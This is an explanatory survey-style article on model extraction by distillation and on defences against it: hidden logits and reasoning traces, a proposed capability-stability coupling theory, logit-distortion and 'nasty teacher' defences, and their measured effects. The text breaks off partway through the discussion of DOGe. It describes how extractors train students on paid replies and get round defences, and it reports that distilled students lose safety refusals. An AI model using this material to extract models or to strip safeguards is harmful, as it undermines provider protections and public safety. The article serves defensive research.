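# Protecting a model's capability from extraction: internal structure, output restriction, access control and reuse detection

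## How a model's capability is copied

A provider is an organisation that owns a model and serves it to users. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build large language models, keep them on their own computers and sell access to them. A customer sends a question or a task, called a prompt, and gets text back. Each reply is a sample of what the model can do, and somebody who gathers enough samples can train a second model to produce similar ones. Machine-learning engineers call this distillation, and they do it routinely with models they own. Security researchers call it model extraction when an outsider does it without permission. An extractor is a party that tries to reproduce a model's capability in this way. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the extractor sends prompts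 through the ordinary paid interface, records the replies, and trains a substitute model on the pairs.

### What a model consists of, and what a customer sees

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model.

The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains a hundred thousand tokens or more. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

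Most leading models now also write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text before the final answer. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The steps are three divisions: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, and 147 = 7 × 21 with no remainder, so the answer is 21. On harder problems, a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens and include abandoned attempts and checks.

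A paying customer receives the model's answers but never its weights. Logits and reasoning traces reveal more than the answers but less than the weights, and providers now hide both.

In December 2023, OpenAI's customers could request the log-probability of every token in a reply, which is the logit shifted by a constant, along with those of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position (OpenAI, *Using logprobs*, 2023). For the GPT-6 family, OpenAI instructs developers to omit that request whenever reasoning is on (*Using GPT-6*), and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether the disappearance of log-probabilities from newer Gemini models was a bug. The reply was that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. Anthropic's interface for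 software written for OpenAI's models ignores the request, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*.

Providers have also restricted access to reasoning traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary instead (Amazon Web Services, *Differences in thinking across model versions*). A separate model writes the summary, and Anthropic provides no setting that returns the raw trace. Anthropic's recent models omit even the summary unless the customer asks for it. OpenAI also provides only a summary, on request (OpenAI, *Reasoning models*). Google returns only the final output by default, with optional summaries and an encrypted record of the reasoning that the customer's software can send back but nobody outside Google can read (Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the format).

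Customers pay for hidden reasoning tokens as well as the ones they can read. One sample response in OpenAI's guide has 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning, so the customer can read 162.

OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that anyone who runs gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, can see its raw reasoning, whereas users of its hosted models cannot.

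### Teacher and student

In distillation one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. Wei and Shu (2026), in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*, write the standard aim as a search for student weights φ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,d\big(S_\phi(x),\,T(x)\big)\,\big]\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

T(x) is the teacher's output on an input x, and S with the subscript φ is the student. The function d measures how much their outputs differ. The expectation averages this difference over inputs drawn from a distribution D, and the tolerance ε is the largest average difference the trainer will accept. Suppose D consists of school mathematics questions, and d is 0 when the two models reach the same final answer and 1 when they don't. If ε is 0.05, distillation succeeds when the student agrees with the teacher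 on at least 95% of such questions.

The condition covers only inputs from D, so a student that meets it when D consists of mathematics problems may still be very poor at law. It also counts agreement with the teacher as success, even when the teacher is wrong. It does not constrain the student's internal structure, which may be completely different from the teacher's.

How the student gets there depends on what the trainer can see. With the teacher's logits, the student can learn to match the whole table of probabilities at every position in a text. The formula in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) adds up, over the positions i of a text y written in response to x, the divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token:

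$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\big\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\big).$$

D with the subscript KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that equals zero only when two probability distributions are identical. After the teacher has written "462 = 3 × 147 +" in the divisor problem, its table might give 90% to "21", 4% to "20" and almost nothing to "cat". A student that trains on these figures learns the right continuation and also which errors are close and which are absurd. Engineers call this extra information dark knowledge, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its loss as a main drawback of distilling through a commercial interface.

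Without logits there is only the text. The student then does ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples, and the examples are the teacher's replies. As *SODA* (2026) sets out the method, training minimises the average of

$$-\log p_S(y\mid x)$$

over prompts x and teacher-written replies y. In other words, it makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

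If the replies are sampled from the teacher's own probabilities, training on text pulls the student towards the same target as training on logits. The text loss, averaged over very many replies, then equals the logit-level divergence plus a constant that the student cannot affect. But text gives far less information per position, because it shows only the token the teacher happened to pick, while the logits give the probabilities of all the tokens. Text also mixes what the student needs with what it doesn't. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* distinguishes the teacher's decisions from its phrasing and tone, which take up part of a small student's training.

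Extractors of commercial models work with text because that is what providers sell. Text is also convenient because the two models do not need to share a vocabulary, as they must when matching logits directly. Training on text alone can be effective. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter student this way until it scored about level with its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on one automatic test of chat replies.

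### An example with 10,000 answers

Suppose a team wants a small model that is good at mathematics. It starts with a model that writes fluent English but often makes mistakes in arithmetic. The team collects 10,000 questions, gives each one to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers with their working. If an answer averages 300 tokens, the team has about three million tokens of the teacher's text.

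Training goes through that text one position at a time. The student receives the question and the teacher's answer up to some point, and computes probabilities for the next token. If the teacher wrote "21" next and the student gives it a probability of 20%, the loss at that position is −log 0.20, or about 1.61. Training then shifts the student's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Once the student gives "21" a probability of 80% there, the loss is 0.22. One pass through the data makes three million such corrections, and a team would commonly make several passes.

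If the team had owned the teacher, it could have recorded the full set of logits at each of those positions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that would be 300 billion numbers in total, so engineers who have access to the logits often store only the largest few at each position.

The last step is to test the student on questions outside the 10,000. A student that has learned the method of repeated division will find the greatest common divisor of a new pair of numbers, while one that has only memorised answers will fail. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes a different test for a student trained on a limited number of teacher replies, without the teacher's weights or logits. It tests whether a limited class of evaluators finds it hard to tell the student's outputs from the teacher's.

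If the teacher had replied with only "21", without the working, the student would have had an answer to imitate but no procedure. Each written step gives the student more to learn from, and a reasoning trace has more steps than a polished solution because it also includes mistakes and the checks that caught them. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, identifies reasoning traces as a prime target for extractors.

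Distillation now also covers training in which the teacher writes no answers for the student to copy. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries many answers and training reinforces those that score well. A stronger model can act as the teacher by scoring the student's answers, and the student learns from those scores.

### Imitation and weight theft

The student's trainer does all of this without access to the teacher's weights. Weight theft is different because somebody steals the weight file itself, by breaking into the provider's systems or with an insider's help. The thief then has the teacher, including abilities that nobody would have thought to query, and doesn't need to train a model. An imitator has to pay for queries and training, and ends up with a different model that is reliable at best on prompts like those it was trained on.

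Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to recover all the weights (also called parameters) of a model with billions of them from its replies, though they warn that recovering even some components can help an attacker. For a large commercial model, imitation and theft of the weights therefore remain separate threats that need different defenses. Securing the servers does not stop a customer from saving replies to imitate the model, and Wei and Shu, whose proposal targets imitation, explicitly claim no protection against stolen weights.

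The distinction also matters legally. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that "theft" is the wrong word for distillation, because the distiller copies no code, and ordinary replies that anyone with an account can get can hardly count as trade secrets. On this view, distillers break the law most clearly when they use false identities or evade bans to gain access.

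### Why providers object, and why they distil as well

The commercial objection to distillation is that it lets a rival gain, in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, capabilities the provider spent years developing. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) raises this objection and accuses three Chinese laboratories of extraction on an industrial scale.

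The other objection is that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with biological weapons, and run filters that check prompts and replies. The filters stay on the provider's servers, so the student doesn't get them. It learns the teacher's refusals only if they appear in its training data, and 10,000 answers to mathematics questions contain none. Wei and Shu say that a student often comes close to its teacher in useful capability but not in stability and control. They give no measurements, though the mechanism is plain enough.

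Sokhansanj points out that nobody has established how far distillation advances dangerous capabilities, or whether a malicious user could get the same help from existing open-weight models. He wants government testers to find out before legislators act. He also has little sympathy for the commercial complaints of companies that trained their own models on humanity's shared writing.

Distillation is widely used in the AI industry. Providers distil their own flagship models into smaller versions that run faster, cost less or fit on a phone, and they also use distillation to adapt models to specialised fields such as the life sciences. Their engineers can use logits and internal activations that customers never see. Developers of open models rely on distillation too; Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating them.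 Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Authorised and unauthorised distillation can use the same prompts and the same training code. The difference is whether the model's provider gave permission, which a single stored reply does not show.

Providers and researchers can respond in four ways. A structural safeguard changes the model's weights or internal computation and aims to make the capability hard to learn from outputs. Output restriction withholds, shortens or alters what the model returns, so that a student model learns less from each reply. Access control uses rules and checks to limit who can query the model, from where and how much. Reuse detection tests, after the fact, whether another model was trained on the provider's outputs or started from the provider's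 weights. Wei and Shu treat these as complementary, but each one costs money, lowers model quality or frustrates customers, so a provider deciding which to fund first needs to know which protects best.

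## The case for coupling capability to internal stability

A structural safeguard would protect a model against every customer without altering its replies or checking anybody's identity. Wei and Shu made the theoretical case for one in March 2026. They start from the premise that a model's useful capability is easier to copy than the controls around it, which they call its governance. They propose training the model so that its competence depends on a regulated internal route, meaning a series of internal steps that stays within set limits. A student model that didn't learn the regulation would then also fail to learn the competence.

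### Capability copies more easily than control

Anthropic asserts that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards". Several experiments support the general claim, though what the students lose varies.

*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) trained LLaMA-3 8B, a general-purpose open model, on replies from a medical model, Meditron-7B. An automatic classifier then judged how this student, its teacher and the original LLaMA-3 answered 50 harmful medical prompts. The student had acquired the teacher's medical fluency, but it answered 43 of the prompts unsafely, compared with 33 for the teacher and 23 for the original LLaMA-3. The teacher is a poor example of a well-controlled model, though, since two thirds of its own answers were unsafe.

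Harmless training data can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), students across model families became more useful after learning benign tasks from a teacher, but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The students had refusals before distillation and lost some of them, even though no one was trying to remove them.

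Deliberately training a model to copy refusals can also make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports an attempt to make models safer in several languages by training them on safe responses from OpenAI's o1-mini. The teacher model complied with only 3.1% of the test's jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Yet the student models became less safe, and their reasoning deteriorated. The paper offers a possible explanation: a refusal results from an internal policy or a chain of reasoning, but the student is trained only on the sentence at the end of it. This explanation is very close to Wei and Shu's view of the problem.

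*DART* (2026) suggests something similar. Its student model learned to reason about when a question calls for treating demographic groups differently, but did not pick up the teacher's safety behaviour. The paper hypothesises that distillation passes on explicit task knowledge but loses implicit constraints. After repair, the model was more accurate than the baseline (68.84% against 38.98%) and less toxic. A trainer who wants the controls can therefore restore them, but an extractor may not want to.

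Distillation doesn't always make a model more permissive. The distilled models in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.52% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. On questions about events after their training data ended, where declining is often the right response, they refused only 8.15% of the time. Their toxicity stayed closer to the baseline than that of models trained with direct fine-tuning or RL.

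All of this concerns outward behaviour such as refusing. In Wei and Shu's theory, stability is a property of a model's internal steps, and a model can be stable while it explains how to make a poison. The lost refusals support their diagnosis, but they are not evidence that a student forced to copy the teacher's stability would also copy its refusals.

### A regulated route through the model

A model passes through a series of internal states while it works on an answer. A state here means the numbers inside the model at a given step. If s with the subscript t is the state at step t and x is the question, a function F gives the next state:

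$$s_{t+1}=F(s_t,x).$$

Wei and Shu assign each transition a burden, b, which measures how much strain the step involves, and they put a bound B on it:

$$b_t\le B_t.$$

A long run of permissible steps can still add up to trouble, so the theory also keeps a running total. The path load L is a weighted sum of the burdens so far, with weights w that make some steps count for more than others:

$$L_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t} w_i\,b_i.$$

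The set of states the model is allowed to occupy is called its feasible region. This region shrinks as the load grows, so a model that has taken many burdensome steps has fewer states available to it.

In a toy case, the state is a single number that starts at 0, and the burden of a step is the distance moved. Every weight is 1 and the bound on each step is 3. The feasible region is the interval from −(10 − L) to 10 − L, so it starts as [−10, 10]. The model takes three steps upward, with burdens of 2, 1 and 2.

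| Step | Burden | Path load | Allowed states | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | −10 to 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −8 to 8 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −7 to 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | −5 to 5 | 5 |

Each burden is below the bound of 3, and the model finishes just inside the interval. Suppose that the model can give the right answer only from state 5. It can't jump there from 0, because that step would have a burden of 5. It can't take an indirect route either, such as going from 0 to 2, back to 1, up to 3 and then to 5, because its load would reach 7 and the interval would narrow to [−3, 3], which excludes state 5. To answer correctly, the model has to reach state 5 through a fairly direct series of moderate steps.

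In a real model, Wei and Shu want difficult tasks to have this character, so that the teacher's competence exists only along such routes. They express the aim as capability-stability coupling: a student cannot match the teacher's capability without also matching its internal stability. In symbols, for every student S in a family of models $\mathcal{F}$,

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{cap}}(S,T)\le\varepsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;\Delta_{\mathrm{stab}}(S,T)\le\delta.$$

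The capability gap on the left could be the difference between the two models' test scores, and the stability gap on the right could be the difference in how often their internal steps break the limits. The tolerances ε and δ are small numbers, and the family consists of models of the same kind as the teacher.

Under Proposition 1, a student trained on a coupled teacher's outputs has three possible outcomes. It may fall short of the teacher's capability, reach that capability but fall short on stability, or acquire both with so much effort that distillation loses much of its advantage as a shortcut.

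The safeguard works only if capability is inseparable from stability and stability is hard to learn from text. If a student model could learn stability from ordinary replies, along with everything else, the coupling condition would hold but the extractor would still have a complete copy.

Research on subliminal learning gives some reason to doubt that text hides a teacher model's internal properties. In these experiments, a teacher passes on its preference for a particular animal to a student through data from which researchers have removed every reference to the animal. Early results suggested that the two models might need to share their initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that they need not share initial weights, training data, size or architecture. However, a preference for an animal is very different from stability over thousands of steps and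 may be far easier to transmit.

To build a coupled teacher, Wei and Shu change the training loss. The usual loss penalises wrong answers, and extra terms penalise breaches of the constraints. For the toy case, such a loss could be

$$\ell=\ell_{\mathrm{task}}+\sum_t\big(\lambda_1 e_t+\lambda_2 d_t\big),$$

where e is the amount by which a step's burden exceeds its bound (zero if it doesn't), d is the distance from the state to the feasible region (zero inside it), and the two λs set how heavily the breaches count. If the first λ is 0.5, a jump from 0 to 5 exceeds the bound by 2 and adds 1 to the loss.

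These penalties shape the teacher, but the extractor chooses the student's loss. The usual loss for distilling from text rewards the student for producing the teacher's words and does not penalise a jump.

Wei and Shu offer the theory as one that experiments could refute. Four predictions follow from it:

- With the same amount of text to learn from, students of a coupled teacher should score lower than students of an equally capable ordinary teacher.
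- A student that matches a coupled teacher on everyday questions should fall behind as tasks get longer or as somebody perturbs the input.
- A student that learns the teacher's regulation as well as its answers should recover more of the capability than a student that learns only the answers.
- Switching off the constraints inside the teacher should damage its capability. If it keeps its scores, its competence never depended on the regulated route.

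Wei and Shu report no experiment on any of them. They describe the work as a theory and withhold the thresholds, the training recipe and the method for reading a model's internal states as trade secrets. An outsider therefore can't compute the burden of a single step in a real model, let alone check whether the coupling condition holds. Coupling also wouldn't stop weight theft, because a thief who copies the weights gets the regulated route too.

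### Students outside the family

The coupling condition covers only students in the teacher's own model family. An extractor needs only text from the teacher, so it can choose any student, including an open-weight model with a different architecture, size and vocabulary.

Extending the family to include every possible student would first require defining the burden for other architectures. The burden is a function of the teacher's internal states, and another architecture has different states, possibly of another size and with no obvious correspondence to the teacher's. The claim would also become much harder to believe, because it would then mean that no model of any design can do what the teacher does in a less regulated way.

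Arithmetic has plenty of counterexamples to claims of that kind. One model might find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 by repeated division. Another might factorise the numbers as 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, then multiply the shared factors, 3 and 7, to get 21. The two models agree on every pair of numbers that both can handle, but their intermediate steps have almost nothing in common. If the coupled teacher divides and the student factorises, the capability gap is zero and the stability gap may be large.

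Proposition 1 allows for this student, which matches the teacher's capability without its stability, so the proposition can be true even when extraction succeeds. A rival that wants a product to answer customers' mathematics questions can use the student for that, and may never find out that it fails a test of internal stability.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguished fidelity (how closely a student matches its teacher's predictions) from generalisation (how well it does on new examples). Students often had surprisingly low fidelity but could still generalise well, which suggests that a student can reach good answers by a different route from its teacher's. However, when the teacher was a large ensemble, a group of models working together, students with higher fidelity also generalised better.

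Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied distillation in language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks. Distillation raised the smaller models' average scores by up to 10%. In mathematics, however, they found no statistically significant relation overall between how well a student did and how often it gave the same answer as its teacher. Good students did not necessarily reproduce the teacher's reasoning steps either. The study compared reasoning using BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases, so two models that reason identically in different words would get a low score. The result therefore suggests, but does not show, that a student can perform well using a different internal route from its teacher's.

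*Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared the internals of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, with those of DistilGPT2, a distilled version with 82 million, on the task of predicting the next number in a sequence. Both models could do the task, but one component of the teacher, which tracked repeated items, had no counterpart in the student. A single component of the student also performed the functions of two others in the teacher. DistilGPT2 has the same basic design as GPT-2 with half as many layers, so a student may reorganise the computation even when it belongs to the same model family as its teacher. GPT-2 had no coupling to prevent this, so a coupled teacher might give a different result.

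Making a student copy the teacher's mechanism takes a separate effort. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) changed the student's training objective to align its internal components with the teacher's. The resulting students used similar mechanisms and outperformed students trained on outputs alone. This gives Wei and Shu some encouragement, since output matching evidently misses something valuable in the mechanism. But students trained on outputs alone still learn a good deal, which may be enough for an extractor.

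### Whether another route fails on harder tasks

The best reply on Wei and Shu's behalf is that an unregulated student only seems to have the capability. It matches the teacher on short, ordinary questions but breaks down on long or perturbed tasks. For example, the student that factorises does well on school-sized numbers, but for numbers with hundreds of digits factorising takes far longer than repeated division. The capability gap would have been obvious if the test had included such numbers.

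Some alternative routes are less fragile. For example, another way to find a greatest common divisor uses only halving and subtraction, and it stays fast for very large numbers. So the reply depends on what real students do, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Haskins and Adams found that disabling individual components harmed their student more than its teacher. Disabling the component that detects numerals reduced the teacher's margin in favor of the right answer by 33% and the student's by 88%. Disabling the components that work out the next number reduced it by 35% in the teacher and 78% in the student. The distilled versions of two other models showed the same weakness. Haskins and Adams attribute it to the students' smaller size, which leaves fewer components to compensate for the disabled ones. If they are right, an extractor with enough money could reduce the weakness by training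 a larger student.

Disabling a component is also a laboratory procedure that customers don't encounter. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) collects cases where the weakness shows from the outside. In one study of models for programming, student models kept their ordinary accuracy, but under adversarial attack their performance dropped by up to 285% more than their teachers' did. The same study found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that ordinary accuracy tests missed.

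The reply should be strongest for long tasks, because errors have time to accumulate. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) studies students that differ from their teachers in attention, the mechanism that lets each new token draw on the earlier text. In 27 of the 36 layers, the students replace the usual attention with a kind that needs less compute because it compresses everything so far into a summary of fixed size. Earlier researchers had trained similar students on fixed texts. Those students did fairly well on short tests but badly on long ones, where they repeated themselves or drifted into unrelated prose. At best they kept 68% of their teachers' accuracy at retrieving facts planted in long texts, and 66% of their teachers' average score in mathematics.

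The collapse happens because one mistake changes both the text that the student has to continue and the compressed summary, so every later prediction starts from a slightly wrong context. A student that has only seen correct text has had no training in recovering from mistakes. Wei and Shu would expect something close to this from a copy without the teacher's regulation.

But retrieval recovered completely when Raje and colleagues had the students write their own long answers while the teacher supplied a correction at every token. The two students also reached 83% and 93% of their teachers' averages in mathematics. Practice on their own mistakes seems to have caused the improvement. After 400 million tokens of it, one student solved 33.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, compared with 17.5% after the same amount of training on the teacher's answers.

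An outside extractor could not do exactly the same, because these students started from the teacher's own weights and learned from its full table of probabilities, neither of which a provider sells. The students also trailed their teachers on the hardest problems, solving 40.4% and 47.5% of AIME 2025, compared with 63.7% and 67.9% for the teachers. Chi and colleagues succeeded with text alone on chat replies, but it is still unclear whether text alone is enough for long tasks.

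Even so, the result weakens the idea that a student with different internals must fail on long tasks. Raje and colleagues hope to show, using more architectures, that a capability need not be tied to the architecture that first learned it, which is nearly the opposite of Wei and Shu's thesis. Wei and Shu could answer that both teachers were ordinary models whose capability was not coupled to internal stability.

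*A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a more persistent failure. The author trained student models on written-out searches for solutions to puzzles such as cryptarithms, where the solver must work out which digit each letter stands for. Students of every architecture tried learned to produce text that looked like a search. They declared branches dead without doing the checks needed to rule them out, and their performance collapsed when they had to solve puzzles on their own. The author argues that this happens because the puzzles have no derivation that runs from left to right. Solving them requires guessing, keeping track of the guesses and backtracking, and a written trace does not teach a student to do that.

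This is good evidence that some competence doesn't pass through visible text. It supports coupling less than it may seem to, because the obstacle comes from the task and not from anything a provider built into the teacher. Wei and Shu's theory leaves open whether a provider could deliberately create the same obstacle for law or programming. The author also discusses a way round the obstacle for these puzzles by having the student memorise the search's finite structure.

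### What an experiment would have to measure

Ordinary distillation already produces fragile students, so a fragile student of a coupled teacher would prove very little without a comparison. The experiment should use two teachers with the same size and the same scores, one trained with the constraints and one without, and distil the same set of students from each. The students should come from several model families, because the objection is about students outside the teacher's family. The researchers would also have to fix what the extractor can see and how many queries it can make, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) insist for any test of a distillation defence in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

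For the long and perturbed tasks, Wang has a formula that fits:

$$\Delta_c(T,S;\mathcal{D}_c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_c}\big[\,d_c\big(\phi_c(T,x),\phi_c(S,x)\big)\,\big].$$

Here c is a capability that the headline score does not measure, such as staying on course through a long proof. The inputs x come from a set of tasks that stress this capability. The function φ records how a model does on each task, and d measures how far teacher and student differ. Suppose that on long proofs the ordinary teacher's students fall 10 points behind it, while the coupled teacher's students fall 30 points behind. The coupling would then account for 20 of those 30 points. If both sets of students fall 10 points behind, the coupling has not widened the gap, even if the students look unstable inside.

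Stability itself is harder to measure, because the burden function is secret and applies to the teacher's own states. A candidate substitute is the alignment score that Haskins and Adams devised. For each component of the teacher they find the most similar component of the student, and they estimate each one's influence by disabling it and seeing how much the model's performance suffers. The score is an average over the n matched pairs:

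$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sigma_k\,\big(1-|u_k-v_k|\big).$$

For pair k, σ is the similarity of the two components, and u and v, which range from 0 to 1, are the influences of the teacher's component and the student's component. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.5 and 0.8 contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.63.

The alignment score picks up differences that test results miss. On sequences of number words, BERT and its distilled version performed more alike than GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 did, yet their internals matched less well (0.84 against 0.94). The score also works crudely across architectures. GPT-2 and the distilled BERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.77. But the score compares which parts of two models matter for a given task and does not track strain from step to step, so a student could score well and still accumulate errors over a long answer. Researchers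 would need to report it alongside results on long tasks.

Researchers would also need to report how much the constraints reduce the teacher's performance. A provider could make any model hard to copy by making it worse, so the comparison is only worth running if the coupled teacher can still compete with an ordinary one.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment or published a reply to the theory. Shu has asked for $150,000 for a year of related work on keeping AI agents controllable as they use tools, store memories and delegate tasks. The request, *Energetic Paradigm Structural Control for AI Workflows*, is an undated page on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. The plan includes a protocol, prototype software and comparison cases from programming, research and compliance, but not a distillation experiment.

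## Structural safeguards that have been built

Wei and Shu have not published a model that uses their coupling, but other researchers have built structural safeguards and measured their effects. Some alter a hosted model so that its replies make poor training material. Others lock a model that runs on somebody else's hardware, so that its weights don't work without a key.

### Models that teach badly

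An early example is the "nasty teacher", which Ma, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Undistillable* (2021). They trained a model to keep giving the right answer while distorting the probabilities it assigned to the wrong ones, the "dark knowledge" that a student model normally benefits from. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DOGe* that such defences assume the student copies the teacher's logits, so they don't apply to an extractor who trains on text.

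Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, defend the logits of language models. They start from a measure of how much the logits reveal beyond the correct next token. If X is the text so far, Y the correct next token and Z the logits, the conditional mutual information is

$$I(X;Z\mid Y)=H(X\mid Y)-H(X\mid Z,Y).$$

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the text for someone who knows only the correct next token, and the second is the uncertainty left after they also see the logits.

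Suppose two texts are equally likely, and "21" is the correct next token for both. One ends with "462 = 3 × 147 +" and the other with "the greatest common divisor of 84 and 63 is". Knowing only the token "21" leaves one bit of uncertainty about which text it was. The logits would probably identify the text, since the runners-up might be 20 and 22 for the first and 7 and 3 for the second. If they do, the conditional mutual information is one bit. If the model gave identical logits for both texts, the conditional mutual information would be zero, and the student would learn only the correct token from the logits.

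Fang and colleagues leave the teacher's weights alone and multiply its logits by a trained matrix. The matrix is an identity matrix, which changes nothing, plus a small learned correction that adds about 0.1% to the model's parameters. They train it on the loss

$$\ell=\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}+\lambda\cos(g,g').$$

The first term penalises a low probability for the correct token, which keeps the teacher's answers correct. The second uses a surrogate student, a stand-in for the model an extractor might train. g is the direction in which the original logits would push the surrogate's weights, and g′ is the direction in which the altered logits push them. The cosine between g and g′ is 1 when they coincide. In training it fell to about −0.2, an angle of just over 100 degrees, so the altered logits pushed the surrogate slightly against the original direction.

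Fang and colleagues prove that no such matrix can increase the conditional mutual information, but this doesn't guarantee a decrease. An identity matrix plus a small correction can almost always be inverted, in which case the altered logits still determine the original ones and the conditional mutual information stays the same. The damage to students probably comes from the misdirected training signal rather than from lost information.

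The table shows the students' scores under standard logit distillation. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 is a harder set. The Qwen students learned from a teacher with 7 billion parameters, and the Llama students learned from one with 8 billion. All the students trained on correct worked solutions, and those in the last two columns also learned from the teacher's logits.

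| Student | Test | Solutions only | Plus original logits | Plus altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | GSM8K | 68.4% | 73.1% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 58.8% | 62.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen 0.5B | GSM8K | 36.5% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3B | GSM8K | 46.9% | 46.3% | 42.9% |
| Llama 1B | GSM8K | 25.4% | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen 3B | MATH-500 | 49.4% | 50.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | MATH-500 | 31.8% | 33.2% | 29.4% |

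The altered logits lowered every score, and one student lost 12 points with another distillation method. But an extractor who noticed the damage could ignore the logits and train on the solutions alone. The defence can therefore remove only the gain from using the logits, which for the largest Qwen student was 4.7 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH-500. On GSM8K, that student still scored higher with the altered logits than with no logits.

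The teacher's accuracy on MATH-500 also fell from 53.8% to 50.4%. This 3.4-point drop is larger than the gain its original logits had given the largest student under any of the four distillation methods in the study. The defence was weaker against students it had not trained against. On GSM8K, it lowered accuracy by an average of 8.8 points for the surrogates it had trained against and 4.5 points for other students.

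Withholding the logits, as most leading providers now do, protects them more completely than any matrix could. Fang and colleagues note that if the logits revealed only the correct token, distilling from them would be the same as ordinary fine-tuning.

### When the customer gets only text

Fang and colleagues did not test students trained only on the defended teacher's text, but their samples suggest that such students would learn well. For example, when asked how many blue birds sit in six trees, the original teacher multiplies and adds to get 32. The defended teacher lists the trees one by one and also gets 32, and its working is just as easy to follow.

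In one of their comparisons, students distilled from text alone scored nearly as well as students that also received the teacher's logits. The general-knowledge test MMLU has no worked solutions, so they had the original Qwen teacher write some and used that text to train the "solutions only" students. The three Qwen students scored 59.9%, 52.6% and 45.0%, and adding the teacher's logits raised those scores by 0.6, 2.7 and 1.1 points.

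Experiments with image classifiers give a more direct comparison. A classifier can return a probability for every category or only the name of the most likely one, and returning only the name is more like returning text. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced a classifier with three models of different designs and averaged their predictions. They trained each model to match the original on ordinary images and to differ from a simulated copy on altered images. On CIFAR-10, a test with ten categories of object, the defended classifier was slightly more accurate than the original (95.5% against 94.9%).

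When the extractor could see probabilities, the defence cut the accuracy of a copied CIFAR-10 classifier from 87.4% to 40.7%. When the extractor saw only category names, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 71.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, accuracy fell from 58.7% to 15.3% with probabilities and from 72.6% to 55.8% with names only. The comparison is rough because the extraction methods and numbers of queries differed between the two settings, but a larger drop with probabilities is to be expected. A provider can distort the probabilities of the wrong categories without any customer noticing, but distorting the top category on ordinary images would give customers wrong answers.

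Text offers more room than a category name, because many different explanations lead to the same answer. DOGe makes use of this. Li, Tan and colleagues retrain only the teacher's last layer, which turns its final internal state into logits, and they tested the result on students that learned from text alone. Up to details of scaling, the loss for each token is

$$\ell=\ell_{\mathrm{task}}-\lambda\,m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{proxy}}\big).$$

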